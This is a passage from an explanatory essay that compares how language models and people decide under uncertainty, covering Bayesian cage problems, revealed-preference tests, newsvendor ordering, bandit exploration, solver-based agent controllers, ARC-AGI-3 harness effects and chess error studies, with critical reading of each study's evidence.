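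These shares are less certain than the efficiencies. Two statistical methods sorted a larger group of Californian students quite differently, although both gave an overall efficiency of about 93 per cent. Paying the Californians for right answers made no significant difference. In other experiments, subjects stated the probability of each cage instead of choosing one. Their implied choices were 96 per cent efficient in a laboratory and 91 per cent efficient online.

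### How the models improved, and where they failed

Mu and colleagues gave the same problems to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (2022), GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024), and let them write out their reasoning. They also examined 500 written answers from each model. All figures are percentages:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cage: agreement with Bayes' rule | 59.4 | 77.7 | 85.5 | 81.9 |
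| Choosing a cage: efficiency | 84.9 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.5 |
| Stating a probability: efficiency of the implied choice | 75.0 | 93.0 | 99.4 | 96.0 |
| Written answers that ignore the prior | 82.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Written answers with a wrong likelihood | 70.0 | 67.8 | 13.6 | – |
| Written answers with a wrong posterior | 98.4 | 72.0 | 21.8 | – |
| Written answers whose choice contradicts the working | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.6 | – |

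GPT-3.5 would have done better by ignoring the balls. Its most visible fault was base-rate neglect, but that explains only part of its loss. A policy that ignored the prior and did everything else correctly would have been about 95 per cent efficient in this design, again assuming that the four priors were equally common, and GPT-3.5 was ten points below that. It often picked cage B when both the prior and the balls favoured A, which no sensible weighting of the two can produce.

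GPT-4 nearly always took both the prior and the balls into account, but usually got the arithmetic wrong. Most of these errors did not lead to a wrong choice, because a wrong posterior often falls on the correct side of one half. Although 72 per cent of its posteriors were wrong, only 14 per cent of its sampled choices departed from Bayes' rule. A calculator would fix these errors but would not help a model that leaves out the prior.

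GPT-4o did most of the arithmetic correctly but sometimes made a choice that contradicted its own result. In one answer it calculated the probability of cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, or about 0.62, and then chose B. A check by hand of 50 GPT-4o answers found such contradictions in 14 per cent, while another model, o3-mini, found them in 4.6 per cent when it graded all 500, so the true rate is unclear. A model's written working may not have caused its choice, but a choice that contradicts the working is still a mistake.

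Mu and colleagues call GPT-4o's performance superhuman. That is fair for stated probabilities, but when choosing a cage, GPT-4o led the students by only one point, and the most efficient group of students reached 99.5 per cent efficiency by one estimate. However, the researchers varied GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to imitate the differences between people. Lower temperatures would have improved its results. The later o1 had almost no efficiency loss.

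### Consistent shopping

When the best answer depends on the chooser's tastes, revealed preference can still test whether the choices are consistent. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes each day. On Monday a portion of meat costs 1 point and a portion of tomatoes costs 2, and she buys 20 portions of meat and 40 of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she buys 40 portions of meat and 20 of tomatoes. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 80 points on Monday, so she chose Monday's basket when she could have had Tuesday's and kept 20 points. On Tuesday she turned down Monday's basket, which would also have cost 80 points. If she always prefers more food to less, no stable set of tastes can explain both choices.

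The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind, including ones that run through a chain of several baskets. The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget in the comparisons so that no contradictions remain. The shopper scores 0.80, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

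*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 25 such choices in each of four areas. One area was food. In the other three, the model divided points between two risky assets, between money now and money in a month, and between itself and a stranger. The model completed each set 100 times, and 347 Americans did the same tasks. The model was more consistent than the people in all four areas. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that its average consistency score was above 0.997.

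The result depended heavily on how the task was presented. The model's score dropped substantially when the researchers wrote "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", even though the budgets stayed the same. It also fell when they listed eleven baskets to choose from instead of letting the model divide the points freely. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025), a later summary of the work, reports that people's scores fell too, but much less.

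This was a 2023 model instructed to give only the answer, whereas Mu and colleagues let their models reason in writing. But even a perfect score would have limited meaning. Afriat's theorem says that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some ordinary utility function could have produced them. Andrews points out that a model that passes would therefore pass any other test of this kind on the same choices, but that the utility function could still be a terrible one. He adds that contradictions are less likely to appear with only two goods and a few budgets, so larger tests may be harder to pass.

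### Ordering for an uncertain demand

The newsvendor problem has a known best answer, but ordering one paper too many costs a different amount from ordering one too few. A shop buys newspapers for 75p, sells them for £1 and cannot return unsold copies. Demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300. One more copy is worth ordering as long as its chance of selling, multiplied by the price, exceeds its cost, so the shop should order 75. If the papers cost 25p instead, it should order 225.

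People tend to order too close to the average demand, which means too much when margins are low and too little when they are high. The share of potential profit lost to this bias varies greatly with the margin. Suppose a shopkeeper always orders 150 units. If each unit costs 25p, she expects a profit of £75 instead of the best possible £84.38, an efficiency of 89 per cent. If each costs 75p, she expects no profit, when the best order would earn £9.38.

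Zhi Chen and two co-authors gave problems of this type to GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model in *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025). According to CUHK Business School's *Does smarter AI generate more human errors?*, the models showed the same bias as people, often more strongly. GPT-4's excess orders at low margins were 70 per cent larger than people's. GPT-4 would calculate the best order correctly and then adjust it for risk, even when every order was sure to make a profit. GPT-4o kept closer to simple formulas and ordered more steadily. Supplying the formula for the best order significantly improved performance.

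The researchers describe a "paradox of intelligence", in which a more capable model makes worse decisions, but three models are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 and did better with the bingo cages, so the results could equally be read as a newer model improving on an older one. Chen says that biases persist in later models, though with different causes. Like GPT-4o's contradictory answers about the cages, the experiment does show that a model can calculate correctly and still make the wrong choice.

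### Decks, boxes and cards

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people, mostly young students in China, on three tasks from psychology. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each person did one task.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, guesses the colour of the box with the coin, and stakes 5, 25, 50, 75 or 95 per cent of their current score on the guess. All five models almost always picked the more common colour. People did so less reliably, especially when the split was six to four.

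People bet cautiously at six to four, often about a quarter of their score, and raised their bets as the odds improved. The models changed their bets much less. Both o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their score whatever the odds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60 per cent, and GPT-4o generally bet less than 50 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro typically bet less than 30 per cent, with a noticeable rise when the odds were good. It was the only model to score lower than people.

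Li and colleagues treat the flat betting as a deficiency and mention that psychologists associate it with addiction and depression. But their benchmark is equally flat, because always staking 95 per cent on the more common colour maximises the expected score. A player who does this for eight rounds, one with each mix of boxes, will increase her score about twentyfold on average. But she has a nearly two-in-three chance of losing at least two bets, which would leave her with less than a seventh of her starting score. The more cautious Kelly criterion sets the stake at 20 per cent when the boxes are split six to four and 80 per cent when they are split nine to one.

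The behaviour of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 was close to ideal if only the average score matters, but reckless if the player also needs to avoid large losses. GPT-4o's flat bets are harder to justify for either goal, because a player who cares only about the average should stake more, and a cautious player should still vary her stake with the odds. A user who delegates such bets needs to tell the model which goal she has, since a model that always picks the likelier colour may still stake the wrong amount.

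The other two tasks involve learning over many rounds. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks with hidden payoffs. Two decks pay well at first but lose more in the long run. All five models moved to the better decks more reliably than people did, though one task is not enough to judge how well a chooser explores unknown options. The two good decks had the same expected payoff, and people used them about equally. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini preferred the one with rarer penalties, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 preferred the one with smaller, more frequent penalties. These preferences did not lower the models' expected payoff here, but they could if the decks were unequal.

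In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players match cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which rule applies, and the rule changes after eight correct answers in a row. Four models made more correct matches than people, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. However, the four better models made more errors by sticking to the old rule than through random slips, while people and DeepSeek-R1 showed the reverse.

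### Rationality benchmarks

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark that combines many such tests across six fields, from psychology to game theory. It tests for biases including base-rate neglect, overconfidence, the sunk cost fallacy and framing effects, which occur when two descriptions of the same options produce different choices. The paper reports that models were highly rational overall, especially the larger ones, and did better in realistic situations than in abstract ones. The models it names, such as GPT-4o and Llama 2, were already old by late 2025.

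An overall score from this benchmark is hard to interpret. Some of its tests have right answers, but others are questionnaires on which a model rates its own self-reflection or enjoyment of thinking. The benchmark also scores betrayal as rational in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but rewards cooperation in its tests of collective rationality. Both standards have defenders, but a combined score doesn't show how well a model meets either one.

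*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4. Like Mu and colleagues, Qian and He compare the expected value of the model's answers with that of the best answers, but they use the difference rather than the ratio. They find a gap across models and tasks. Training on human preferences and taking the most common of several answers each reduce the gap but don't close it. Longer reasoning also helps, but with diminishing returns.

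On mathematics and programming problems, however, a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so the gap is the error rate. Failing to solve a hard equation is not irrational in the ordinary sense. For open-ended conversation, nobody knows the best answer, so the researchers use DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers in its place. On one set of questions, the gap was 0.22 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and 0.12 for the larger Qwen2.5 72B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged that comparison. It comes from the same developer as the reference model and may have favoured answers in a familiar style.

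Staying consistent across separate questions seems harder for models than solving a single self-contained problem. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, though far fewer when models used more reasoning. He also cites 2025 work by Paleka and colleagues on logically linked forecasts, such as the probabilities that an event will and won't happen. Even reasoning models gave many forecasts that could not all be right, and the more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The bingo-cage test cannot detect this inconsistency because each problem contains everything needed to solve it.

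### Have the models seen these problems before?

Psychologists have used problems like these for decades, and the published versions are probably in the models' training text. A high score may therefore show only that a model recognises a well-known problem. The model might be repeating a stored answer, which would be useless for new problems, or it might have learned Bayes' rule from textbooks and be applying it to new numbers. The second would be a real ability, though a fragile one if it works only when the problem looks familiar.

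The bingo-cage results are hard to explain by memorised answers, because the best choice changes with the prior and the number of balls. Mu and colleagues also used a seven-ball version in which the marked balls were more common in cage B, so drawing more of them was evidence for B rather than A. A model that had memorised "many marked balls means A" would have failed badly, but the models made fewer mistakes than in the six-ball version.

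To test whether the models depended on familiar wording, Mu and colleagues replaced the cages and balls with ponds and fish. Agreement with Bayes' rule went from 63 to 69 per cent for GPT-3.5, from 85 to 83 for GPT-4 and from 94 to 92 for GPT-4o, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With only 100 trials of each version, though, the test could easily have missed a real drop of five points. The new story also kept the structure of the old one and still stated the prior outright, whereas people making everyday choices often have to realise that a base rate matters and then find it.

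Li and colleagues reworded their tasks and changed the payoffs to make memorised strategies less useful. They also tested GPT-4o on further variants that rescaled the scores, moved the task to a medical or economic setting, or gave the model a different age or gender. Its behaviour stayed broadly the same. By contrast, *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, Nanyang Technological University's summary of a 2025 study, reports that models reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario, although they answered identical scenarios more uniformly. Consistent behaviour under one set of rewordings is therefore weak evidence of consistency under another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

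The fall in GPT-3.5's shopping scores fits the objection best. The model scored high when prices were stated in a way that many published experiments use, and lower when they were stated in an equivalent but less common way. Chen and Liu mention too little training on unusual formats as one possible reason. The result doesn't show that newer models have the same weakness, but it does show why testing in a single format is not enough. Andrews suggests generating many new choice problems and checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Such a test has no answer key for a model to memorise, and researchers can vary its wording freely.

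## Repeated choices and learning from feedback

When a chooser doesn't know the odds, she gets a payoff from each choice and also learns something about the option she picked. She can do badly even if she calculates correctly, because she may stop trying other options too early.

### Two options and a thousand choices

Suppose a website owner can show visitors either of two headlines. One gets a click from 60 per cent of visitors and the other from 50 per cent, but she doesn't know which is which, and each visitor sees only one. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. With 1,000 visitors, the better headline earns 600 clicks on average and the worse one 500, so settling on the worse one costs 100 clicks. This shortfall is her regret:

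regret = sum over options of (gap to the best option × expected number of times chosen)

If she alternates between the headlines forever, her regret is 50.

A greedy rule tries each headline once and then always shows the one with the better average so far. There is a 20 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.4) that the worse headline gets a click on its first trial and the better one doesn't. The better headline's average is then zero and the other's always stays above zero, so the rule never shows the better headline again. The rule loses about 20 clicks on average from this case alone, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

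She could instead test both headlines for a fixed number of trials and keep the winner. With 10 trials of each, her expected regret is about 33, because she picks the wrong one almost a third of the time. It falls to about 16 with 100 trials of each, then rises to about 40 with 400, nearly all of it from the test itself. The best length depends on the size of the gap between the headlines, which she doesn't know.

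Upper-confidence-bound rules avoid this problem by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and choosing the highest total. In UCB1, a standard version that Seldin analyses, the total is

average so far + √( 3 × ln t / (2 × N) )

where t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has tried the option. Suppose that after 100 visitors one headline has an average of 0.6 from 80 trials and the other has 0.5 from 20. Their totals are about 0.89 and 1.09, so the rule shows the second headline next. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate, so a poor option gets fewer and fewer of them.

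With two options, the regret of UCB1 over T choices is at most about 6 × ln T / gap. If the gap between two headlines is 10 percentage points, that is about 830 clicks over a million visitors, compared with 100,000 for always showing the worse headline. Over 1,000 visitors the bound is 415 clicks, which is no useful guarantee because always showing the worse headline would lose only 100. The bound also rises as the gap shrinks, because a gap of 1 percentage point takes about 100 times as many trials to detect as a gap of 10 points, while each wrong choice loses only a tenth as many clicks.

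Thompson sampling, named after a 1933 proposal by William Thompson, uses chance instead of a bonus. The learner keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and then sees 6 successes in 10 for one headline and 5 in 10 for the other, it will show the second about a third of the time. After 60 in 100 and 50 in 100, that share falls to about 8 per cent.

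Both methods assume that the success rates stay fixed. For outcomes that an opponent may have chosen in advance, Seldin describes a rule called Hedge, which picks at random but favours options with smaller past losses. It requires the results of every option, including those it didn't choose. With two options and 1,000 rounds, its expected regret, meaning its extra loss compared with the best single option over the whole period, is at most about 37, whatever the outcomes. But if the better option changes halfway through, a learner can have low regret and still do much worse than one that switched.

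### When one choice changes the next

Unlike a bandit problem, a Markov decision process allows the current choice to change later options. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the cost of each action, and the probability that an action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must contain everything relevant about the past.

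The best policy follows from an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

In words, the lowest expected cost from a state is the cost of the best next action plus the average cost of finishing from the state that follows. The expression in square brackets is the action's value, here stated as a cost. Suppose a technician can restart a broken router, which takes two minutes and works half the time, or replace it, which takes ten minutes and always works. If she must replace the router when a restart fails, restarting first has an expected cost of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 minutes. Replacing it immediately takes 10, so she should restart it first.

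If the costs and probabilities are known, a computer can solve the equation for every state. If the chooser can't see part of the state, such as which fault a phone has, she can keep a probability for each possibility and treat those probabilities as part of the state. Such a problem is called partially observable and is usually much harder to solve.

### How language models explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems described in words. In one problem, one of five buttons paid off 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only in one set-up. The prompt in that set-up included a hint that exploring was useful, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary, calculated by an outside program, of how often each button had been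 pressed and its average payoff. In other set-ups the models often dropped the best button early and never tried it again. These models are now outdated, but much newer systems have a counterpart to the outside summary.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour in Google's 2024 Gemma 2 models. The smallest tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its prompt, even a bad one. The larger ones mostly avoided this but still settled on an early favourite and left other options untried. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful choices, made the models explore more.

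Reasoning before each choice also helps, at least when payoffs are stable. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated random exploration from directed exploration, which favours options the chooser knows little about. With fixed payoffs, models that reasoned first used both kinds about as much as people did. This fits the success of all five models in the Iowa Gambling Task, where the good decks stayed good. When payoffs change, a chooser has to retry options that were worse earlier to find out whether they have improved. Under these conditions, the models were worse than people at directing their exploration, although their regret was sometimes similar.

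### When feedback has nothing to teach

Exploration has no benefit when the chooser already knows the odds. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with human subjects on a 30-round newsvendor problem. Demand had the same known odds in every round, so sales in one round carried no information about the next. People's orders still varied widely from round to round, while the models' orders stayed close to the best quantity. Experimenters often find that people in this task chase demand, ordering more after a round with high demand.

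This differs from GPT-4's strong bias in *Large Language Newsvendor*, but GPT-4o ordered relatively steadily in both studies.

The main experiment of Feng and colleagues suggests that consistent choices can also be systematically wrong. The models and human subjects acted as sellers in 60 auctions, each with 1, 4, 7 or 10 bidders. Before each auction, they set a reserve price, the lowest acceptable bid, between 0 and 100. If the highest bid met the reserve, that bidder paid the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever was greater. The best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders, and it is about 42 under the bidder valuations that match the reported profits.

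| Seller | Average reserve price | Average profit per round | Share of best expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reserve price | 42 | 37.7 | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 34.5 | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 34.1 | 90% |
| No reserve price | 0 | 33.2 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 33.0 | 87% |
| People | 27.3 | 32.8 | 87% |

The figures for the best reserve price and for no reserve price are theoretical averages that assume each of the four numbers of bidders was equally common. Feng and colleagues say the models converged on rational, profit-maximising behaviour, and the models did earn more than people overall. But GPT-4o and the human subjects earned only about as much as a seller would with no reserve price.

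The reserve price matters most when there is one bidder, because no rival bid can push the price up. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average reserve of about 2. A fixed reserve of 2 earns about 1.5 per round in that setting, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5. People made a different mistake, raising their reserve to nearly 40 when there were ten bidders, where it makes little difference. The models were told their profit after every round, but each simulated seller varied its reserve very little, so it got little evidence about what a higher reserve would earn.

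Examples of other people's choices changed the models' behaviour more than advice did. Feng and colleagues gave the models the first 30 rounds of a human seller's record and had them play the remaining rounds. They then measured the gap between the distributions of the models' prices and the seller's, where 0 means identical. The gap was about 0.62 without the record and 0.31 when the models had the record and were told to copy the seller. It was still only 0.40 when the prompt included the record but explained the best strategy and asked for maximum profit. A record of past decisions can therefore make a model's choices more like those in the record, even when the prompt explains how to do better.

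### Knowing the right action without taking it

Schmied and colleagues also asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write out the upper-confidence-bound calculation and act on it. The written reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time. When it was correct, the model still took the greedy action 58 per cent of the time and the best action only 21 per cent. The researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. GPT-4o similarly sometimes calculated the right bingo cage and then chose the other, but far less often.

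*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar gap inside the network, where a model may hold useful information that never appears in its written reasoning. In one environment, the model had 24 steps to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid and was shown only the four neighbouring squares, plus what it had already been shown. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 13 per cent of maps, GPT-OSS-20B on 55 per cent and Qwen2.5-32B on 58 per cent. In many runs, the model moved back and forth between the same squares.

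The researchers trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activity, to predict how far each possible move would leave the model from the goal. On new maps, the probe ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one in 58 per cent of states for Qwen2.5-7B, 38 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and 34 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. The reverse happened in fewer than 2 per cent. In a simulated web shop, where the task was to click the more promising of two products, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40 to 44 per cent of cases, against 8 to 13 per cent for the reverse.

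The probe learned from 1,200 maps with correct answers, so it may have found information that the model never used to compare moves. Luo and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal activity directly. Pushing the activity in the direction that the probe reads had small and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. They then learned a different push from how activity changes when the values of the available actions change. This had a more consistent effect, especially in the later layers. These results support the claim that the models failed to use information they contained, but they also show that the choice does not simply depend on the direction the probe reads.

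Applying the second kind of push during play raised the number of test maps on which Qwen2.5-7B succeeded from 14 to 30 out of 100. GPT-OSS-20B improved from 58 to 64 and Qwen2.5-32B from 59 to 68, though these smaller gains could partly be luck. During steering, the software also replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's best legal move, which may account for some of the improvement. All three models are small and no longer new, so the gap may be smaller in the strongest current models.

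### Letting a solver make the decision

If a model can estimate the odds but doesn't act on them well, another program could choose for it. In *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents*, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) tested this in a simulated world where a coding agent could be in any of 46 states and each move took some minutes of work. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a one-page description and asked it to estimate the probability of each outcome. An ordinary algorithm then used those estimates to solve the decision process. The resulting policy averaged 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a policy based on the true probabilities.

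When the model chose each move itself, tasks took 32.96 minutes with quick judgements and 32.21 minutes with reasoning, just 10 and 8 per cent longer than with the solver's choices. The model's choices matched the solver's in only 54 and 59 per cent of states, so many of the disagreements must have made little difference, as with the bingo cages.

This is evidence that a model's skill at estimating can differ from its skill at choosing, but a single artificial world is a narrow basis for a general claim. Claude wrote that world, including its probabilities, so a Claude model may have found them unusually easy to guess. The world's list of states already contained everything the decisions required, whereas in real work somebody has to find a suitable list. The choices made with reasoning also came from the older Claude Opus 5, so the newer model might have done better.

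The main experiment of Vatsa and Eiers used the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps simulated customers with phone faults. To illustrate their method, suppose a customer can't send picture messages and eight earlier customers had the same complaint. Six had roaming switched off while abroad, four had airplane mode on and four had the wrong network setting. Some had several of these faults at once. Checking roaming or airplane mode takes one exchange each, and checking the network setting takes two. Dividing each fault's frequency by the length of its check gives 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the agent should check in that order. This order takes 21 exchanges across the eight customers, while the other five orders take between 22 and 30.

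The real version has 14 checks. A program called a controller reads each message, works out the state, and sends the next instruction from a template. It calls the language model only when the state doesn't determine what to say. This is practical because differently worded messages often lead to the same state. In 1,721 training conversations, the agents wrote more than 18,000 different messages but reached only 69 decision states. Only 2 of 965 test conversations reached a state that hadn't appeared in training.

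The final controller raised the number of tasks Qwen3.8-27B solved from 33 of 114 (29 per cent) to 109 (96 per cent). Claude Opus 5.5, the stronger model, solved 110 (96 per cent) alone and 112 with the controller. Its accuracy had almost no room to improve, but its cost per conversation fell from 49 cents to about 1 cent.

Results from an earlier controller, on a different set of 114 tasks, help to explain where Qwen's improvement came from:

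| Set-up | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen alone, with reasoning | 62 | 18.7 |
| Qwen with a checklist in its prompt | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with a checklist and reasoning | 103 | 19.5 |
| Controller with no model | 90 | 0 |
| Controller and Qwen, checks in the solved order | 102 | 4.9 |
| Controller and Qwen, checks in random order | 97 | 6.5 |
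| Controller and Qwen, with reasoning | 112 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 alone | 111 | 17.0 |

Making the checks in a random order solved almost as many tasks as using the optimised order, so the benefit came mainly from carrying out every check. Without the controller, Qwen usually failed by passing the customer to a human before finishing the checks. Reasoning doubled its score, so the headline comparison, which had reasoning switched off, overstates what the controller adds to Qwen at its best. With reasoning on, putting the checklist in the prompt closed most of the remaining gap, but the model still had to be called at every turn.

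The solver mattered more for ordering stock. InventoryBench is a harder variant of the newsvendor problem, in which the agent has to learn about demand and delivery times as it goes. A policy computed by the solver, with no language model, scored 0.625 on the benchmark's profit measure, compared with 0.538 for the best published method. About half of the policy's gain over a standard operations-research rule came from better estimates and half from better decisions. On 60 randomly chosen cases, the policy scored 0.598 and Claude Opus 5.5 with the best published strategy scored 0.560. This evidence is weaker than that from the telecom tests because the researchers saw results on the whole benchmark while developing the policy. For the telecom tests, they drew new tasks after freezing each controller.

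Elsewhere the method added little. For failed software tests at Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, the solved policy cost $14.16 per failure. Rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23, a difference that could be due to chance. The controllers did not improve results on two retail customer service benchmarks. When the agent repaired faults in a mathematics library, the state determined only 15 to 22 per cent of its turns, because most of the work was writing code.

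The telecom results also come from a single benchmark with 19 types of fault. Language models played the customers, who may have been more predictable than real ones, and a coding agent wrote the controllers under the researchers' direction. A company with similar routine work has good reason to try the method, but it shouldn't expect the same rise from 29 to 96 per cent.

### Environments with unstated rules

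Vatsa and Eiers could list the states and moves before they solved anything. That isn't possible in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without stating the rules or the goal, so the system has to discover them by acting. The score depends on whether the system succeeds and how many actions it needs compared with people, who can solve all of the environments.

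Progress has been fast. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that the best score at release was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on one harness and 99.9 per cent on another on 3 September.

A harness is the software that connects a model to an environment. It passes on what happens, carries out the model's moves, and determines how much of the past the model can still see. The 62.7 per cent figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider so that models can be compared like for like. The 99.9 per cent figure comes from a harness designed by OpenAI, whose context-management features control what information the model can still see during a long game.

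The 37-point difference most likely arose because the second harness gave Astra a better record of what it had already learned. A newer model or easier games cannot explain the difference, since both results came from the same day. A player who learns that a red tile ends the game, and then loses that information, has to use extra actions to learn it again. In the language of decision processes, the harness helps determine the state on which the model acts. Similarly, GPT-4 in 2024 explored well only after an outside program had summarised its results.

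The lower score is therefore weak evidence that Astra can't work out unstated rules. The higher score shows what Astra can do with a harness suited to it, and a company that builds its own software around the model may get a different result. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is better evidence that the models themselves improved, though developers also had six months to prepare for this type of game, which may explain some of the rise.

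## Chess, Go and other games with fixed rules

Unlike the environments in ARC-AGI-3, chess and Go have known rules. Those rules stay fixed, the games involve no chance, both players see the whole board, and a computer can generate as many practice games as the budget allows. These games are therefore useful for studying how complexity affects a learned policy, because noise, scarce data and changing rules can't explain its errors.

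### Self-play, policy and search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network outputs a probability for each legal move (the policy) and a forecast of the game's result (the value).

A search then looks ahead from the current position. At each step, it explores the move with the highest total:

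average value found so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here c is a constant. Like the upper-confidence-bound rules for bandit problems, this rule gives a bonus to moves that the search has rarely tried. But the bonus also depends on the policy, so the search spends little time on moves to which the network gives a low probability. The program plays the move with the most visits.

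Training adjusts the network's policy towards the search's visit counts and its value estimate towards the game results. The network learns to immediately pick the moves that took hundreds of positions of search to find, which in turn improves the next search.

AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. However, *Diversifying AI* (2023) notes that the top engines were still getting stronger every season, so it was unclear how close they were to perfect play. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) adds that an engine's games against itself have varied results, whereas games between perfect players would always have the same result from the same starting position.

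### Endgame tablebases

An endgame tablebase lists the result of perfect play for every position with a few pieces left. A computer builds it by working backwards from checkmates, which it marks as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. The computer repeats this until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

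Chess tablebases now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man produced the first free seven-piece version, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

A tablebase gives an exact definition of a mistake as a move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. This definition treats a slow win and a quick one as equally good. It also doesn't apply to positions with more pieces than the tablebase covers, where most of the game takes place.

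### What predicts human mistakes

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used tablebases to check 24.6 million moves by online amateurs and 880,000 by the world's strongest players, all with six or fewer pieces on the board. They measured a position's difficulty by the share of legal moves that are mistakes, which they call its blunder potential. A simple formula fitted the results well:

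chance of a mistake = b / (c × (n − b) + b)

There are n legal moves, b of them are mistakes, and the player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given bad one. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players, which gives these error rates:

| Share of legal moves that are mistakes | Amateurs | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
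| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this formula, a top player in the hardest of these positions makes more mistakes than an amateur in either of the others.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict whether individual moves were mistakes, using a sample in which half were. Features of the position gave 75 per cent accuracy, and blunder potential alone gave 73. The players' ratings gave 55 per cent and the time left gave 53, little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Neither improved the prediction when added to the features of the position.

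Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. The finding also depends on how much the positions in the sample differ. Among moves made in exactly the same position, ratings predicted mistakes with 62 per cent accuracy. In a few common positions, stronger players made more mistakes than weaker ones.

More time helped mainly when players had about ten seconds or less left. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, probably because they stopped to think when they didn't know what to do.

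Strittmatter and colleagues compared professionals with an engine of similar strength. They didn't need a tablebase for this, so they could study whole games. Complex positions made the professionals depart from the engine's choices more often, but their moves were not systematically worse than the engine's. This is compatible with the tablebase results, since both professionals and engines can make mistakes in difficult positions. When the professionals chose a different move from the engine, it tended to be worse if they were ahead and better if they were behind. Time pressure made them depart from the engine's choices more often and play worse.

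### Learned engines against perfect play

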